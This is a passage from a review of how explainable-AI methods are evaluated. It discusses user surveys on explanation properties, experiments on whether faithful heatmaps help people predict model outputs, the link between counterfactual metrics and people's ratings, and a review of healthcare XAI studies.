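- Capability assessment: a manager works out what the model can and cannot do.
- Adapting control: a user learns how the model handles her data so that she can change its behaviour.

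The list leaves out contesting a decision, which is what a rejected applicant may want to do.

The researchers surveyed 35 XAI experts and, separately, 32 lay users with experience of investing. Each expert imagined one of five AI systems, such as a tool for assessing loans or diagnosing patients, and rated how important every property was for each use, from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("very important"). The lay users did the same for an AI investment adviser, after short exercises that taught them what the properties meant. They did not rate debugging, since few of them would ever do it.

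Each cell below gives the experts' average, then the lay users'.

| Use | Faithfulness | Stability | Translucence | Highest-rated of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | 4.30 / 4.38 | 4.01 / 4.15 | 4.25 / 4.25 | Faithfulness / faithfulness |
| Debugging | 4.61 / – | 4.27 / – | 4.06 / – | Faithfulness / – |
| Auditing | 4.54 / 4.78 | 3.83 / 4.12 | 4.43 / 4.28 | Faithfulness / faithfulness |
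| Decision support | 4.14 / 4.31 | 3.83 / 3.94 | 4.11 / 4.38 | Interactivity / translucence, tied with communicating the model's uncertainty |
| Domain learning | 4.20 / 4.28 | 4.17 / 4.38 | 4.23 / 4.09 | Translucence / stability |

Of the three properties, stability varies the most in rank. Experts ranked it second for debugging but only seventh for decision support, and lay users ranked it first for domain learning. This makes sense because a loan officer making a decision needs to understand one case, while an economist studying a domain wants patterns that hold for many people.

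The importance of some other properties depends much more on the use. Experts rated completeness at 4.37 for auditing, where it came third, and at 3.11 for decision support, where it came last. Unlike a busy loan officer, an auditor has to know about everything the model considers.

For capability assessment, lay users rated comprehensibility and personalisation highest, at 4.28 each, and faithfulness 4.12. Liao and colleagues conclude that people would give up some faithfulness for an explanation that is easier to understand. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because participants still rated faithfulness highly and could rate every property as very important without having to choose between them.

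Many of the differences are also too small to interpret with so few participants. For instance, the experts' overall ratings for faithfulness and translucence differ by only 0.05. In the combined results, auditing was the only use for which one property, faithfulness, clearly came first.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that opinions about imagined situations may not match what people do in real ones. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught fewer of the AI's errors with the kind of explanation they preferred. An experiment would therefore be needed to find out which properties help people, since the survey only shows which ones they think they need.

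### Using the ratings as weights

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to decide where an explainer is suitable. An evaluator would score the explainer on each property, multiply each score by the property's rating for a given use, and add up the results. Dividing by the sum of the ratings keeps the total between 0 and 1:

weighted score = sum of (rating × score) / sum of ratings

Suppose explainer A scores 0.9 for faithfulness, 0.6 for stability and 0.3 for translucence, while explainer B scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The table uses the combined ratings from both surveys, in the same order.

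| Weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing (4.66, 3.97, 4.36) | 0.607 | 0.698 |
| Decision support (4.22, 3.88, 4.24) | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Equal weights | 0.600 | 0.700 |

B wins for both uses, and the results are almost the same as with equal weights. A would win at auditing only if faithfulness had a rating of about 8.6, and the highest possible rating is 5.

The weights have so little effect because most of the ratings are close to 4. The scale also starts at 1, so a property that everyone considers unimportant would still count a fifth as much as one that everyone considers vital. Subtracting 3 from every rating would exaggerate the differences, but B would still score higher for auditing, by 0.69 to 0.62.

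Including properties whose ratings vary more helps only slightly. Liao and colleagues expect an explainer that shows similar past cases to be stronger on comprehensibility and communicating uncertainty than on stability and completeness, and therefore to suit decision support better than auditing. If it scores 0.8 on the two strong properties and 0.3 on the two weak ones, its weighted score is 0.57 for decision support and 0.54 for auditing. The order matches their prediction, but the gap is too small to base a decision on.

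Adding up scores also lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. An auditor cannot use an explanation that names the wrong features, even if it states its limits openly, so minimum scores would suit her better. If she required at least 0.8 for faithfulness, A would pass and B would fail. She would have to justify that minimum by what could go wrong in the audit, which the ratings do not show.

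The scores may not be comparable either. Translucence has no standard metric, so nobody can say whether a translucence score of 0.8 is as good as a faithfulness score of 0.8. The ratings are more useful for deciding which properties to measure, a use Liao and colleagues also recommend.

### Faithfulness scores and useful heatmaps

A high score matters only if it makes some difference to the person receiving the explanation. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this for heatmaps with 1,150 participants. People studied images with a model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for new images without heatmaps. The researchers divided these people's accuracy by that of people who had never seen a heatmap, so a result above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

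In the first of three tasks, the model used the background to tell huskies from wolves, and participants had to discover this. In the second, it classified leaves in a way that non-experts would find hard to work out. The third used ordinary photographs from ImageNet, half of which the model had misclassified. A control group saw heatmaps that highlighted eye-catching regions without using the model.

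| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful explainer for images of huskies and wolves and the least useful for ImageNet, where no explainer helped. A heatmap can show that a model relies on snow instead of the animal, but it is much less informative when the model relies on the right object and still misclassifies it.

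None of the faithfulness metrics that Colin and colleagues examined predicted which heatmaps would help. How complex a heatmap was and how hard it was to tell what it highlighted predicted failure better. But the study had only six explainers per task, so it could have missed a moderate link between faithfulness and usefulness.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay users the more practical task of deciding whether a classifier had labelled an image correctly. Users saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or three similar training images.

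| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM was no more useful than a heatmap unrelated to the classifier. For dog breeds, the Extremal Perturbation heatmaps and the similar images made people significantly less accurate.

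Nguyen and colleagues also found that three popular computed scores correlated poorly with people's accuracy. But all three scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object. That is closer to measuring plausibility, so the poor correlation is not evidence against faithfulness metrics.

### Varying only the correctness of the explanation

Explainers differ in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making their own explanations and varying only their correctness.

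Their 200 participants saw irregular curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. A curve was class A if it had an added peak and class B if it had an added valley. The peak or valley took up 15% of the curve and looked much like the random bumps around it, so people needed the heatmap to find it. The labels came from this rule rather than an actual AI, so the researchers knew exactly which region each heatmap should highlight.

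One group saw heatmaps that covered the right region completely. For the other groups, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways until it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the right one. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without it. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
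|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and nobody at those levels got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of 15 percentage points.

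People's accuracy hardly fell between the 70% and 55% levels, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a threshold below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation is that accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. The steps from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% reduced accuracy by similar amounts (6.6 and 8.1 points), so a steady decline that stops near 50% would fit the results about as well as a threshold.

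Even with fully correct heatmaps (100% overlap), many participants did little better than guessing, though 23 of the 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. When asked for the pattern, only 12 of those 23 could name the right one, although some of the others may have found it hard to put into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and not the curve beneath it, possibly because they did not understand what the heatmap was for.

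People's own ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. With fully correct heatmaps (100% overlap), 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%, where people were almost guessing. Ratings correlated moderately with accuracy at 100% overlap (0.28 to 0.43), but most correlations were close to zero at the other levels. A questionnaire would therefore have been least informative about the less accurate heatmaps, which most needed checking.

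The experiment shows that faithfulness can make a large difference to understanding when people have no other information. A higher score on a common metric may not have the same effect. Overlap with a known region can be measured only in artificial data, and metrics such as infidelity or deletion could rank the same heatmaps differently.

### Computed scores and people's ratings of counterfactuals

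Researchers usually score counterfactual explanations with computed metrics, assuming that better scores mean better explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these metrics with the opinions of 167 people.

The study used 85 counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese someone is, or whether a patient has heart disease. Participants answered five questions about each one, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. People who gave a high rating on one question tended to give high ratings on the others, so the researchers averaged the five ratings into a single quality score.

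Over all 85 counterfactuals, only one of the seven metrics correlated significantly with this score, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed case is to other cases in its new class than to cases in any other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

The results also depended on the subject. One metric measures how unrelated the changed features are to each other. Its correlations with people's ratings were mostly negative for mushrooms and positive for obesity. For heart disease, no metric had a significant correlation with any rating. (Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and the published averages seem to follow that order. If the correlations do too, people's preferences were the opposite of those the paper describes, but they would still differ between subjects.)

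Researchers often report several metrics together in the hope that they complement one another. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by training models to predict people's ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. On average, every type of model did worse than guessing the mean rating. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination accounted for 33% of the variation, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse. The 33% is probably an overestimate, since it is the best of 127 attempts.

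The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Participants also disagreed with one another a good deal, which limits how well any metric could have predicted their ratings. The results are good evidence that none of these metrics can replace people's opinions, but not that the metrics are unrelated to those opinions.

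The results also do not show that the metrics fail to measure what they are meant to. All 85 counterfactuals changed the model's output, so they were all faithful in that respect, but they differed in how large or how typical the changes were. Dembinsky and colleagues note that faithfulness and plausibility do not necessarily correlate, and that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with their cultural background. A faithfulness metric that closely matched such ratings would be suspect. It is more worrying when a metric fails to predict how well people perform, as in the study by Colin and colleagues.

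### What makes laypeople and experts trust a model

Han and colleagues tested whether 22 computer science students and 22 doctors took into account the F-score, the share of similar cases in which a surrogate agrees with the model.

Participants imagined they were advising an organisation on which image classifiers to adopt. They saw a heatmap and an F-score for each classifier, then rated it from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (+2). The heatmap highlighted either a sensible part of the image or an irrelevant one, and the F-score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The researchers made up the heatmaps and F-scores, and told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate.

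The tasks were to tell male monarch butterflies from females, monarchs from a similar species, and one lung condition from another in chest X-rays. The researchers taught only the students to tell the sexes apart, so the students were the experts on that task and the doctors were the laypeople. Both groups were taught to tell the species apart. Neither group was taught about X-rays, so the doctors were the experts on that task.

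| Group | Change in trust with a sensible heatmap | Change in trust with a high F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (8 comparisons) | +0.95 to +1.81, all significant | −0.11 to +0.82, none significant |
| Laypeople (4 comparisons) | −0.10 to +0.25, none significant | +0.09 to +0.80, one significant |

Experts clearly trusted a classifier more when the heatmap agreed with what they knew. One doctor reported checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the only significant result supporting this was for butterflies. For X-rays, the students' trust did not depend significantly on the heatmap or the F-score.

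The paper also misprints its significance threshold as 0.0001. The researchers divided 0.05 by their 36 tests, which gives about 0.0014. If the threshold were 0.0001, the laypeople's only significant result and three of the experts' eight would no longer be significant.

The experts' approach is reasonable if the heatmap is faithful, because a classifier that ignores the relevant anatomy deserves suspicion. But a heatmap with an F-score of 0.05 shows almost nothing about the classifier, so doctors shouldn't trust or reject the classifier based on how sensible the heatmap looks. Experts did both even though they could see the score. A hospital could prevent many such errors by testing heatmaps for faithfulness and showing doctors only those that pass.

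### What healthcare studies measure

Studies that measure both the explanation and its effect on people are rare. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people, usually doctors, used explanations of a working AI system. They sorted the studies by the six uses that Liao and colleagues defined. Fifty were about decision support, 24 about capability assessment, 9 about domain learning, 3 about debugging, 1 about auditing and none about adapting control.

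| Property | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | about 30 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Stability | 3 |
| Completeness | 3 |
| Faithfulness | 1 |

None of the properties the reviewers found in these studies corresponds to translucence. Faithfulness and translucence, the two properties Liao and colleagues' participants rated highest overall, are therefore almost absent from the healthcare studies. The review covers only studies with people, so some teams may have measured faithfulness in separate papers. But a doctor's poor result is much easier to interpret if the same study also establishes whether the explanation was accurate.

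The human measurements are often weak as well. Seventeen studies measured understanding only by asking people how well they understood. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider such samples too small for meaningful conclusions and recommend thorough interviews when few doctors are available.

They also collected 85 reported links between properties, mostly between people's perceptions and their experience of the system. For example, users' trust, their confidence and how useful they found an explanation were linked to whether it contained what they expected. This agrees with Han and colleagues' results for experts. The evidence for any one link is thin, though, because it comes from only a few papers.

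Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise evaluators to consider model-centred properties, such as faithfulness and completeness, when the purpose is to audit or improve a model. For decision support, they concentrate on outcomes such as performance, reliance and confidence. Liao and colleagues' participants wanted faithfulness for decision support too; experts rated it 4.14 on average and lay users 4.31. Their view is reasonable, because a doctor who looks at a model's heatmap to decide whether to follow the model is in effect auditing it for each patient.
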